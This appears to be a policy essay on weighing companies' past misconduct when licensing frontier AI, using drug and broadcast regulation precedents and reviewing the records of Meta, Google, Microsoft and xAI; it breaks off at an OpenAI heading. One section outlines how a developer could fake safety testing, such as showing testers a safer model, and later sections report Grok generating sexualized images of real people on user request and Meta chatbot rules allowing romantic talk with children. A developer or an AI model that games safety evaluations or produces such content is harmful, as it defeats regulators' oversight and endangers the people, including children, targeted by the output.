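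The integrity policy covered only applications that relied on data from Paonta Sahib. In November 2011, while the policy was in force, the FDA allowed Ranbaxy to sell the first generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, with exclusive rights. Eban (2013) reported in *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’* that the company recalled 41 lots a year later because they contained particles of glass. The glass was a production fault rather than a false test result, so the recall doesn't prove that the FDA was wrong about the Lipitor data. But the FDA had reason to look harder at Ranbaxy's other plants, because they had the same senior managers as the plant it knew had falsified records for years.

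Even so, the integrity policy did more than debarment. It took effect four years before the guilty plea, and the plant was still on the list in August 2026.

### Companies too important to exclude

The harshest sanction is exclusion from Medicare, Medicaid and other federal health programmes. The Office of Inspector General, the part of the Department of Health and Human Services that investigates fraud, can impose it. Exclusion would ruin most drug companies, because the programmes won't pay for anything an excluded company makes.

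Exclusion is mandatory after a conviction for certain crimes, including felony health-care fraud, and then lasts at least five years. This applies even to a company with a unique or essential product, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. For other offences, the office can choose whether to exclude the company. An excluded company can appeal to an administrative judge and then to the courts, but the exclusion normally takes effect in the meantime. When the term ends, the company has to apply for reinstatement.

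In September 2009 the Justice Department announced a $2.3 billion settlement with Pfizer, then the world's largest drug company. Pfizer had promoted its painkiller Bextra for uses and doses that the FDA had refused to approve because of safety concerns. The settlement consisted of $1.3 billion in criminal penalties and $1 billion for civil claims about Bextra and three other drugs. Pfizer denied the civil allegations, according to JURIST's *Pfizer settles health care fraud suit for record $2.3 billion* (2009).

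Pfizer already had a record. In the Justice Department announcement, Mike Loucks, the acting US attorney in Massachusetts, said that Pfizer had been breaking the same laws while settling with his office over an earlier case against Warner-Lambert, a subsidiary it had recently bought.

Pfizer's subsidiary Pharmacia & Upjohn Company Inc. pleaded guilty, not Pfizer itself. Techdirt's *How Pfizer And The US Gov't Set Up A Fake Subsidiary* places the subsidiary four levels below Pfizer in the chain of ownership. The programmes excluded this subsidiary, which had never sold a pill, and kept paying for Pfizer's drugs. In 2007, Pfizer's *Pharmacia Subsidiaries Reach $34.7 Million Settlement with DOJ* had already announced that the same subsidiary would plead guilty to offering an illegal payment to a vendor.

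*Feds found Pfizer too big to nail*, a CNN investigation by Griffin and Segal (2010), reported that prosecutors decided against exclusion because they believed it would probably lead to Pfizer's collapse. Patients on Medicare and Medicaid might then lose access to its drugs, employees who had nothing to do with the fraud would lose their jobs, and shareholders would lose a great deal of money.

The danger to patients was a serious reason not to exclude Pfizer, because no other company could legally make many of its patented drugs. The losses to shareholders were a weaker reason, since shareholders had gained from the illegal sales. Techdirt doubted that a collapse would have been so bad and expected other companies to take over Pfizer's products. That could have worked in the long run, but transferring production of a medicine takes time, and patients would have needed their prescriptions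 filled in the meantime.

The government did require Pfizer to sign a corporate integrity agreement, under which its executives and directors had to certify compliance every year and the company had to publish detailed disclosures. But in testimony to the Senate, Inspector General Levinson (2011) worried that some companies might believe his office would never exclude them, because patients depended on them too much. They might then treat fines as a cost of doing business and continue the fraud for as long as it was profitable.

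His chief counsel, Lewis Morris, discussed the alternatives in an interview with Armstrong for the magazine *Pharmaceutical Executive*. He said a generic manufacturer couldn't use its patients' needs to avoid exclusion, since somebody else could supply the same drug the next day. The government could tell a company with a unique drug to sell it to a competitor. A parent could have six months to sell the subsidiary that committed the fraud, with exclusion if it missed the deadline. Morris also wanted to exclude executives who could have stopped the misconduct and didn't.

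Excluding executives leaves the supply of medicines intact, and the office had already tried it. In 2008 it excluded three executives of Purdue Frederick, who had pleaded guilty to misdemeanours over the marketing of the painkiller OxyContin. In 2012 an appeals court agreed that the office could exclude them but found that it hadn't justified the 12-year term. As at Three Mile Island, the regulator also had to deal with the organisation they left behind. In 2020 the related company Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to three federal felonies for conduct after the first case.

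### False safety data in AI

A regulator of frontier AI would rely on developers' own test results, so a false safety report is the closest equivalent of a false drug trial. It matters more than most harms on a developer's record, because a developer that lied about its tests has weakened the evidence for every model it submits, while an unexpected accident with one model may be little guide to the safety of the next.

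These medical frauds have clear parallels in AI development. A developer could copy Bolar by giving outside testers a safer version of a model than the one it planned to release. It could copy Ranbaxy by reporting that it had tested for dangerous abilities at intervals during training when it had really run all the tests at the end, too late to stop training. Changing a model after the tests without telling the regulator would resemble what Copley did.

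But fraud is harder to prove in AI. Drug manufacturers follow detailed testing protocols, so an inspector can compare what they did with what the protocols required. AI developers choose many of their own methods, and even an honest developer's test can miss an ability that users discover a week later, so a regulator should not treat a wrong result as a lie. It could make lies easier to detect by requiring developers to keep the full logs and a copy of each version they test, so that outsiders can repeat the tests.

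The FDA's integrity policy is a good model for responding to a developer that has misled the regulator. The regulator could stop accepting the developer's test results and require independent ones until an audit showed that the problem was fixed. It would also have to work out which other results came from the same staff or testing software, and Ranbaxy's Lipitor recall is a reason not to define that group too narrowly.

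The policy would need a time limit. Even the 18 months that Diagnostic Products spent on the list would be a very long time in AI, and an open-ended suspension could destroy a developer before anyone had established the facts. Congress required a hearing within ten days for temporary refusals, and that deadline would suit AI better.

Outright exclusion would be harder, because each of the few leading developers supplies businesses and public agencies that would object to losing it. Excluding one would also leave its rivals with less competition. Like Pfizer, a leading developer could reasonably doubt that the government would exclude it.

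This doubt matters because deterrence depends on how likely a penalty is as well as how large it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer would gain $1 billion by hiding a bad test result, and has a 50% chance of getting caught and paying a $1.2 billion fine. The expected fine is $600 million, so hiding the result is profitable. Suppose the government could also exclude the developer, which would cost the developer $50 billion. If the developer thinks the government would never do this, nothing changes. If it sees a 2% chance of exclusion after being caught, the expected cost rises by $500 million to $1.1 billion, and hiding the result is no longer profitable. A milder sanction that cost $2 billion would have the same effect if the government used it in half the cases it caught.

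An AI regulator should therefore have penalties it would be willing to use. It could refuse permission for a new model, because customers could keep using the old ones, whereas exclusion from Medicare stops payment for drugs that patients already take. Compulsory outside testing is even easier to impose, because it uses the developer's time and money but takes nothing away from users. Banning the executives responsible would also leave the service running. However, forcing a developer to sell a model to a competitor would spread a dangerous technology and might strengthen an already dominant company.

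AI also differs somewhat from patented medicine, because many customers can switch chatbots in an afternoon. That makes developers more like generic manufacturers than the irreplaceable ones Morris describes. Switching is much harder for an agency that has built a model into its classified systems. By imposing export controls on two of Anthropic's models, the US government has also shown that it will act against a leading developer, although excluding the whole company would have been a much bigger step.

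To stop a developer from having a subsidiary plead guilty in its place, a record test could count the convictions of all its affiliates together, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act does with their revenue and spending.

Counting affiliates wouldn't remove the incentive to bargain. If a conviction leads automatically to exclusion, a company will fight hard to avoid that particular conviction, and prosecutors who fear the consequences may help it. They can charge a lesser offence, choose another defendant or settle without an admission. The public record then understates what the company did. Congress could reduce this problem by letting an AI regulator make its own findings about false safety data, as the FDA can under the integrity policy, and choose a proportionate response.

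## Whether harm in one business counts in another

Nuclear, banking and drug regulators mostly examined misconduct in the industry they regulated. But some AI developers have their longest records in other businesses, as Meta and Google do in social media, search and advertising. A regulator would have to decide whether a privacy violation or a failure to protect children in those businesses is evidence about how safely a company would build frontier AI.

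American broadcasting regulators have long had a similar problem, because many radio and television stations belonged to companies whose main business was not broadcasting. The Communications Act requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, to consider an applicant's character. Congress left the FCC to decide whether a crime in another industry counts.

### Westinghouse and the price-fixing conspiracy

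In 1961 Westinghouse Electric, General Electric and several other manufacturers were convicted of conspiring to fix the prices of heavy electrical equipment. Westinghouse owned 15 broadcasting stations through a subsidiary, and their licences were up for renewal.

The FCC renewed 14 of the licences early the next year. *The Programming Paid Off* (1962), a report in the trade magazine *Broadcasting*, explains that the commissioners did so partly because the crime had little connection to the stations. The conspiracy concerned an unrelated product, the most senior person convicted was a divisional vice president three levels below the parent's president, and the broadcasting subsidiary had its own board and officers. The stations' own record was also "uncommonly good". They spent a larger share of their budgets on programmes than most stations did, and they had largely kept their promises to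 the FCC.

Under a policy from 1951, the FCC weighed misconduct outside broadcasting against an applicant, and Westinghouse had a long history of antitrust trouble. The commissioners warned that if the company broke competition law on this scale again, they would have to question whether they could believe even its most serious commitments.

Commissioner Robert Bartley dissented because nobody had established who was ultimately responsible for the stations. If the parent company, Westinghouse Electric, was responsible, its disregard for the law might spread to the stations. If it wasn't, it might have delegated too much power to subordinates. Bartley wanted a hearing on how often Westinghouse Electric had changed or overruled the broadcasting managers' decisions. An AI regulator could ask the same question about a technology company and its supposedly independent AI laboratory. Minutes of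 past decisions would show whether anyone had overruled the laboratory's safety staff, whereas an organization chart shows only who has the power to do so.

The FCC's chairman, Newton Minow, wanted to renew Westinghouse's licences for only 12 months and then review the whole company. He called the problem "corporate schizophrenia", because Westinghouse had committed crimes but was also one of the best broadcasters in the country. He thought the honesty of station managers offered little reassurance if their superiors were unreliable.

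Broadcasting (1962) noted that General Electric's renewals were still pending. Unlike Westinghouse, General Electric held its licences directly rather than through a subsidiary. If the FCC had treated the two companies differently for that reason alone, it would have given every owner a reason to put its stations in a subsidiary.

### RKO General loses a station

RKO General, a subsidiary of the tyre manufacturer General Tire, owned television stations in Boston, New York and Los Angeles. In 1965, a competitor opposed the renewal of its Los Angeles licence. The FCC later decided that its findings about the Boston station would also settle the other two cases, and in June 1980 it ruled RKO unfit to hold any of the three licences.

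In *RKO General, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1981), Judge Mikva, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the loss of RKO's Boston licence on only one of the FCC's four complaints against the company.

The oldest complaint was about reciprocal trading, in which companies bought advertising on RKO's stations in return for business from the group. The court thought this too weak a reason to take away a licence. Such deals became clearly improper only later, and the FCC had previously ruled that essentially the same conduct didn't count against RKO. The court also doubted that the FCC could use RKO's conduct between 1961 and 1964 to predict how RKO would behave in the 1980s.

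RKO had also filed inaccurate financial reports. The FCC concluded that RKO had done so knowingly, but didn't hold a hearing where the company could contest that. Mikva accepted that RKO's records were poor but ruled that the FCC couldn't infer deliberate deception from that alone.

General Tire's own misconduct was far worse. The company admitted to bribery and fraud abroad and to secret cash funds for political contributions at home. But the FCC treated this only as making the other complaints more serious, and the court agreed that it wasn't disqualifying by itself.

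RKO lost the Boston station because of how it responded to the General Tire scandal. In December 1975 a rival applicant told the FCC about the alleged bribery and secret accounts. Although General Tire had been answering questions from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) since May 1975, RKO told the FCC in January 1976 that the charges had "no factual or legal foundation". FCC rules required applicants to report important changes within 30 days, but RKO didn't report the formal investigation that the SEC opened in February. It also waited until May to pass on the SEC's preliminary findings, which General Tire had given its shareholders three months earlier.

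RKO argued that its statements were technically correct, that it had followed its lawyers' advice and that nobody had shown the FCC was misled. Mikva rejected all of this and quoted a 1946 Supreme Court decision: "The fact of concealment may be more significant than the facts concealed." It also did not matter whether RKO was protecting its parent company or the parent had withheld the information from RKO, because the FCC would go without it either way.

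The court sent the New York and Los Angeles cases back to the FCC. In April 1982 the Supreme Court declined to hear RKO's appeal over its Boston license, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Court lets license removal stand at Boston TV outlet* (1982).

So RKO lost a valuable station for hiding misconduct that would not, by itself, have led the FCC to take away the licence. This makes sense if the purpose is to predict how a licensee will behave. The FCC had already seen RKO withhold information from it, but to use General Tire's bribery as evidence, it had to guess how a tyre company's behaviour abroad would affect a television station in Boston.

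The ruling on reciprocal trading also matters for AI, where standards of good practice are new and still changing. Few people in 2020 would have criticized a developer for releasing a language model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. A regulator should judge old conduct by the standards of its time, or it will mostly penalize developers for having started early.

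### The FCC's character policy

Before 1986 the FCC had no general policy on character, and its decisions were inconsistent. In the 1970s and early 1980s it could consider any type of misconduct, according to the Broadcast Law Blog. It adopted a narrower policy in December 1985, according to *Character evaluation of broadcast applicants* in the Code of Federal Regulations, and published it the following month.

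*Contemporary Media, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (Garland, 2000), an appeals court opinion, describes this 1986 policy and how it changed. Originally, the FCC would concentrate on violations of communications law and its own rules. It would generally count other misconduct only if it involved fraudulent statements to government agencies, crimes of false statement or dishonesty, or violations of competition law connected with broadcasting. The exception was misconduct terrible enough to "shock the conscience".

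In 1990 the FCC decided that this was too narrow. It reasoned that a company or owner willing to commit serious crimes might also break FCC rules, so it would consider any felony conviction. The FCC still uses the amended policy and cited it in 2026. A conviction for price-fixing, which is now a felony, would therefore count even if it involved electrical equipment.

*Contemporary Media* tested the wider rule. Michael Rice was the sole owner of companies that ran five radio stations in Missouri and Indiana. In 1994 he was convicted of 12 felonies for sexually abusing five children, and the FCC later revoked the stations' licences. The companies argued that the crimes were unrelated to broadcasting. Judge Garland replied that the FCC depends on licensees to police themselves, so any felony conviction is relevant, though it may not be decisive. He added that someone willing to commit such crimes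 could well be unwilling to obey rules about honesty, and that this case was an example. The companies had told the FCC that Rice played no part in management after his arrest, but he was heavily involved.

This is weak evidence that violent criminals are more likely to deceive regulators, because it is a single case and the charges themselves gave the companies a reason to lie. The companies conceded that deliberate misrepresentation would justify revocation on its own, so the court didn't need the inference.

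From these cases and policies, the FCC's current rule on misconduct in other businesses comes down to this:

| Part of the rule | What the FCC does |
|---|---|
| Misconduct that counts | It considers any felony, fraudulent statements to any government agency, and competition violations related to the media |
| Proof | It generally requires an adjudicated finding, meaning a violation established by a court or agency, except where the conduct would "shock the conscience" |
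| Look-back period (how long past conduct counts) | It generally disregards conduct more than ten years old, and gives recent misconduct more weight |
| Effect | It weighs the misconduct against factors such as intent, frequency, the role of owners and managers, repairs and the company's record in broadcasting |

The ten-year limit dates from the 1986 policy. The *RKO* court noted that earlier FCC precedents on renewals treated conduct during the preceding licence term as relevant. Terms then lasted three years. Either limit fits the evidence that old misconduct predicts less than recent misconduct, but under a three-year limit a company could wait until a serious offence no longer counted.

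The proof requirement protects companies from rumours, but it also lets them pay to avoid a finding. In January 2025 the FCC's staff renewed the licence of WTXF, a Fox station in Philadelphia. A nonprofit had objected because the cable channel Fox News broadcast false claims about Dominion's voting machines after the 2020 election. Fox had settled Dominion's defamation suit for $787 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The Nevada Broadcasters Association's *This Week in Regulation for Broadcasters* (2025) reports that the staff found no evidence that WTXF had broadcast the claims, and no final court decision attributing egregious conduct to the station's owner. The settlement had ended the case before a court could make one.

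Many privacy cases against technology companies end in settlements without an admission of wrongdoing. An AI regulator that used the FCC's standard of proof would miss much of what those companies did, unless it could make its own findings, as the FDA can.

### The case for counting social media and privacy

Justin Rosenstein helped build Facebook's early products and now runs a nonprofit that promotes democratic governance. Rosenstein (2026), in *I helped build Facebook and saw it go wrong*, argues that every social media company reasoned that if it didn't do something, a competitor would, and he thinks AI companies now reason the same way. The Digital Citizens Alliance, an online safety group, points out that some of them are the same companies. It says Meta, Google and others have repeatedly launched products quickly, offered voluntary commitments and made real changes only after a public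 outcry. For example, it says Meta received more than 1.1 million reports of Instagram accounts belonging to children under 13 and disabled only a fraction of those accounts.

Rosenstein wants citizens' assemblies with the power to set binding limits on AI. The Alliance wants independent testing before release, enforceable protections for children and much larger fines. Neither is calling for a company's permission to build frontier AI to depend on its record.

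Rosenstein's argument also works better as a reason to regulate everyone. He says the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, along with Elon Musk, are caught in the same trap. If all of them are under the same pressure to grow and ship products, the pressure can't help a regulator tell a careful developer from a careless one, but each company's response to it can. For example, two social media companies may both have feared losing teenagers to a rival, but only one may have delayed a feature its staff thought was unsafe.

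A better reason to expect a company's behaviour to carry over is that the same executives may be in charge of both businesses. Mark Zuckerberg has run Meta since he founded it, so he has the final say over the risks it takes with both Instagram and AI. At Westinghouse, by contrast, the guilty managers were in another division and well below the top. The *RKO* court noticed that the FCC was harsher on individual owners than on corporate ones and saw little justification for the difference. The distinction makes even less sense for a public company whose founder controls most of the votes.

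Companies also tend to keep their procedures when they enter a new business. A researcher who finds that an app is harming teenagers and one who finds that a model can help design a weapon may have to take their warnings to the same committee. If that committee has always launched products on schedule despite warnings, the second researcher has reason to worry that it will do so again. A company also tends to be about as candid with regulators in the new business as it was in the old one, since the same senior lawyers and lobbyists often deal with regulators about all of its products.

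### The case against

Content moderation and the containment of dangerous AI models can involve completely different teams and hazards. Moderation requires huge numbers of small decisions about posts, and even a good system makes many mistakes, which the company can correct on appeal. Containing a dangerous model depends on a few critical tasks, such as protecting its weights from theft and stopping a release when a test goes badly, and one mistake could be irreversible. A company could be mediocre at moderation and excellent at containment, or the other way round, so its moderation record, good or bad, shouldn't count for much.

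Many of the harms blamed on social media are also diffuse and disputed. When a drug company sells pills with glass in them, everyone can agree on what went wrong. It is much harder to establish how far social media has damaged teenagers' mental health, because the heaviest users differ from other teenagers in many ways, and some may use it more because they are already unhappy. A regulator that counted this harm against an applicant would first have to settle a scientific dispute. It could more easily establish that a company had hidden its own research on the subject.

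The studies of repeat misconduct don't establish whether a company that causes harm in one business is more likely to cause harm in another. The link between non-financial penalties and later accounting corrections suggests that some carelessness or dishonesty carries over from one activity to another, but accounting is very different from AI safety.

Counting conduct in other businesses would also burden some developers more than others. Anthropic has never run a big social network, so it can't have a bad record in that business. This is less of a problem if the regulator treats a blank record as neutral and gives diversified companies credit for relevant good conduct, as the FCC did with Westinghouse.

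The objections are stronger against counting harms than against counting dishonesty or contempt for rules. A regulator could therefore ask whether the behaviour behind each past incident would be dangerous if the product were a frontier model. For example, a company that misled a privacy regulator about its data could mislead an AI regulator about its tests, but leaving an offensive joke online has no obvious equivalent in containing a model.

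### Conduct that carries over strongly

Deceiving a regulator should count heavily whatever the subject, because a company that lies when the truth would cost it money will have even more reason to lie about a model that cost billions to train. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of developers are careless, and that 10% of careless developers and 0.5% of careful ones have deceived a regulator. A finding of deception would then raise the probability that a developer is careless from 10% to 69%.

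A reasonable person might give less weight to a junior employee's false statement if the company itself found and corrected it. Some would also discount deception in a field far from AI, such as tax. The FCC counts fraudulent statements to any agency, which seems right when senior managers knew about them.

Breaking a regulator's order is strong evidence too. A first privacy violation might result from a vague law or an honest misunderstanding, but an order specifies what a particular company must do. Permission to build frontier AI would also come with conditions, so a regulator would want to know whether the developer had obeyed earlier ones. A large company under a 20-year order covering thousands of systems will probably break it somewhere. The case for moving a breach into a lower group is strongest when the order was ambiguous, or when the company reported a technical breach and fixed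 it.

A record of suppressing safety research matters because an AI developer's own staff may be the only people who know about a new model's dangers. If a company's managers hid a safety study of its social media product or punished the person who wrote it, outsiders have reason to doubt that they would be told about dangers in the company's AI models.

This is the most debatable item in the group. Managers cancel research for ordinary reasons, such as cost and poor methods, and it can be hard to prove that they were trying to hide something. Counting this item could also discourage companies from doing research at all, because a company that never studied whether its app harmed children has nothing to suppress. Anyone who worries most about that incentive would rank this item lower. It might be better to keep it in the top group only when managers falsified or concealed results or retaliated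 against staff, and to also count a deliberate failure to investigate an obvious danger.

### Conduct that carries over partly

Thieves can reach customer data and model weights through many of the same weaknesses, such as stolen passwords, unpatched software and employees with too much access, so a history of poor security is relevant. But a social network has to make its users' data available to a vast number of systems, while a developer can keep its most sensitive weights on far fewer machines and guard them more closely. The attackers may also differ, and a company that has kept out ordinary criminals may still be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service.

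How much a security breach should count depends largely on whether the AI laboratory relies on the same security team and network. If it does, and managers had ignored a warning before the breach, the breach should be among the harms that count most. A breach should count less if it happened at an outside supplier, or if the company has since rebuilt its security and had outsiders test it.

Launching a product against internal advice may be only weak evidence of carelessness, because someone objects to almost every major launch at a large company and executives can't agree with everyone. The earlier example assumed that ignored warnings were ten times as common among careless developers as among careful ones. For social media launches, overruled objections might occur at 60% of careless developers and 30% of careful ones. An overruled objection would then raise the probability of carelessness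 from 10% to only 18%, instead of 53%.

Such launches belong in the top group in some cases. A written warning from safety staff about serious physical harm is much stronger evidence than a designer's complaint that a feature is addictive, especially if the executive who dismissed the warning now decides when to release AI models. The regulator should judge that dismissal by what the executive knew at the time, because it can be evidence of recklessness even if the launch went well.

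### Conduct that hardly carries over

Ordinary product disputes, such as those over refunds, patents and contracts, are so common that a regulator can learn almost nothing from them about whether a company is careless. If 95% of careless large companies and 90% of careful ones have lost such a case, a loss raises the probability that a company is careless from 10% to 10.5%. A regulator could learn more from one well-documented warning than from months spent on these cases.

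It is harder to say how much competition violations should count. The *RKO* court would not let old reciprocal deals decide a station's future, and the 1986 policy excluded competition violations unrelated to broadcasting. But someone who thinks the main danger in AI is a reckless race between developers might care a great deal that a company broke the law to beat its rivals. Copyright disputes could also count for more if a court found that a developer had knowingly used stolen material to train its models, because that would be a deliberate violation in the AI business itself.

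Unpopular speech policies should carry the least weight. A company's decision to ban or allow a politician's posts has no clear bearing on whether it can contain a dangerous model. Officials also have a clear temptation to misuse such decisions. In 2026 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, ordered early reviews of the licences of ABC's television stations, whose renewals weren't due to begin until at least 2028. On November 25, Judge Loren AliKhan temporarily blocked the reviews, finding that the companies were likely to succeed on their free speech claim and that "This is not a close case" (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). AliKhan also refused to dismiss the lawsuit (Lindsay, 2026, *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order*).

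Complaints like these come from both sides of politics. In January 2025, the FCC rejected the challenge to Fox's Philadelphia station and, on the same day, a complaint that the city's ABC station had favoured Kamala Harris, according to PhillyVoice's *FCC dismisses 2023 petition against FOX29's license renewal* (2025).

However, not everything a platform does with content is a speech policy. If a company ignores a legal duty to remove images of child abuse, a regulator could reasonably treat that as seriously as breaking an order. If a company tells a regulator that it enforces a rule but secretly exempts its most profitable users, the regulator should count the deception, whatever it thinks of the rule.

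## What the records of frontier AI developers contain

Meta, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all have something on their records that a regulator would want to examine, but the evidence varies in quality. The strongest items are adjudicated findings. Others are settlements in which the company paid or changed its behaviour without admitting wrongdoing, allegations that no court has tested, and incidents that the company disclosed itself. In a few important cases outside these categories, an outside reviewer examined the evidence and published its conclusions without a trial.

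### Meta

Meta has the longest record of the six. In 2012, when the company was still called Facebook, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered it not to mislead users about their privacy. According to the FTC (2019), Facebook broke that order four months after it became final, when it removed a notice from its main privacy page while still giving outside apps data about users' friends. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop sharing this data, but the FTC alleged that it continued until at least June 2018. Facebook also allegedly decided whether to punish app developers for breaking its rules based on how much money it made from them.

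Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle the FTC's allegations without admitting them. The new order set up an independent privacy committee on Facebook's board and required Mark Zuckerberg to certify compliance every quarter, with personal civil and criminal penalties for a false certificate. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had broken the new order too and proposed to pause its product launches. Meta called the FTC's action a political stunt.

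The trials over young users in 2026 produced firmer findings. In March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties. CBS News' *New Mexico court orders Meta and Instagram to pay $567M* (2026) reports that the jurors concluded Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health and hid what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its services. In August, the judge added $567 million, most of it to pay for treatment. Meta planned to appeal the verdict, according to Fortune (2026), so a higher court could still overturn it.

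The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she became hooked on their services as a child (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, so for a regulator this verdict is weaker evidence than a finding that Meta knew of a harm and hid it.

In a much larger case, four states went to trial against Meta in Oakland in August, on behalf of a group that had sued the company in 2023. Meta settled in the second week, before the jury reached a verdict, and admitted no wrongdoing. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports a payment of up to $17.1 billion for 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion for Texas in a separate deal. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the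 settlement the same day, after questioning the lawyers about its details (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

The size of the payment is a poor measure of how serious Meta's conduct was. The guaranteed minimum is $12.2 billion, and the rest depends on whether rivals such as TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Meta will pay over ten years, and *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* puts its 2025 revenue at $201 billion (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). Even the maximum payment would be less than 1% of that revenue each year.

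A regulator would learn more from the evidence about what Meta knew. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that internal studies had found young users having harmful experiences far more often than Meta admitted in public, according to Ruwitch (2026), in *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*. The states also accused Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, of publicly promoting a feature that encourages teenagers to take breaks but that very few of them used. Meta denied the states' allegations in court, and because of the settlement, Zuckerberg never testified in Oakland.

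In June, Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled that if the federal law on children's data applied to Meta, the company had neither given parents the notice nor obtained the consent that the law requires. She left the disputes over deception and harmful design for the trial.

Meta said the settlement built on its longstanding efforts to support parents and teenagers. The California Attorney General's Office reports in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) that users under 18 will face a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, and an independent auditor will check whether it complies. Most of the obligations last ten years, but the auditor will evaluate them for five, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office.

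Meta's rules for its AI chatbots matter more to a record test because they concern AI itself. In August 2025 Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, described an internal document that allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesperson then called them "erroneous" notes and said company policy prohibited content that sexualizes children (Chalfant, 2025, *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots*). It is hard to see how so many senior people approved a document with such a serious error. Senator Ed Markey complained that Meta had not changed the rules until Reuters exposed them.

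Internal emails filed in the New Mexico case suggest that Zuckerberg approved minors' access to chatbot companions after safety staff warned that the chatbots were capable of sexual interactions, according to LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*. Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively. Days before the trial, the company suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a version with parental controls (Fortune, 2026). If the emails are accurate, Zuckerberg overruled his safety staff about an AI product, and he still runs the company. An AI regulator would want to read the emails in full rather than rely on either side's summary.

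Lists of harms compiled by campaigners also need careful checking. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) write that Meta admitted facilitating the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. In 2018, Facebook conceded only that it hadn't done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji also criticize Meta for dissolving its Responsible AI unit in 2023 and for handing risk assessments of new products to AI. Meta has said that it automates only low-risk decisions and that people still review new and complex ones.

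### Google and Microsoft

Google's record consists largely of privacy settlements. In 2012 it paid $22.5 million to settle claims that it had violated a 2011 FTC order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. Google denied violating the order, and one commissioner voted against the settlement because it allowed that denial.

In 2019 Google paid the FTC and New York State $170 million to settle allegations that YouTube had collected data from viewers of children's channels without their parents' consent. According to the complaint, which quoted YouTube's sales pitches, YouTube told toymakers that it was a leading way to reach young children but told an advertising company that it had no users under 13. After the settlement, YouTube began treating data from anyone watching a children's video as a child's data.

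Google later paid $391.5 million to 40 states over location tracking, and in 2025 it agreed to pay Texas almost $1.4 billion over several privacy claims. Both times it said the claims concerned old policies it had since changed. In September 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco awarded $425.7 million to users because Google had kept collecting data on their app activity after they switched off a tracking setting. The jury didn't find that Google had acted with malice. Google promised to appeal, saying the jury had misunderstood its products.

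YouTube's sales pitches are probably the most worrying part of this record for an AI regulator. If the complaint was accurate, the company told different audiences different things about a fact that triggered legal duties.

Microsoft's most relevant case is a 2023 breach of its email service, in which hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, investigated the breach for the US government. Its 2024 *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the breach and that the company's security culture was "inadequate". The State Department, one of the victims, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

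The board also criticized Microsoft for a lack of candour. In September 2023 the company published an explanation of how the hackers probably got in. By November it had told the board that the explanation was inaccurate, but it did not correct the post until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

This finding came from an official review, not a court or tribunal, but Microsoft didn't contest it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report, and Microsoft tied part of its executives' pay to security. The same month, ProPublica published a former employee's claim that Microsoft had dismissed warnings about a different flaw, which Russian hackers later used against federal agencies. Microsoft replied that it takes all security reports seriously.

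Microsoft's security record would matter even if it trained no frontier models, because other developers train and run theirs in its data centres. An intruder might be able to steal several companies' models.

### xAI

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X got Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualized images of real women and, in some cases, of children. Within weeks, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop, and Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened formal investigations. A bipartisan coalition of American attorneys general also made demands of xAI.

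A regulator should treat illegality as alleged, because none of these steps is a finding that xAI broke the law. The images were public, and Grok had clearly made many of them. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. X at first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then announced in mid-January that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

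The company had also received a warning. Reuters reported in January that child safety and consumer groups had written the previous August that Grok's image tools were close to producing fake sexual images in large numbers. A letter from outsiders is weaker evidence than a warning from a company's own safety staff, who know how the product works, but this one described almost exactly what happened.

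Grok had also failed in other ways. In May 2025 it began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions and promised round-the-clock monitoring. Two months later Grok praised Hitler on X, and xAI apologized and blamed another change to its code. The first failure could have been bad luck, but the second is evidence that the monitoring xAI had promised was inadequate.

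### OpenAI

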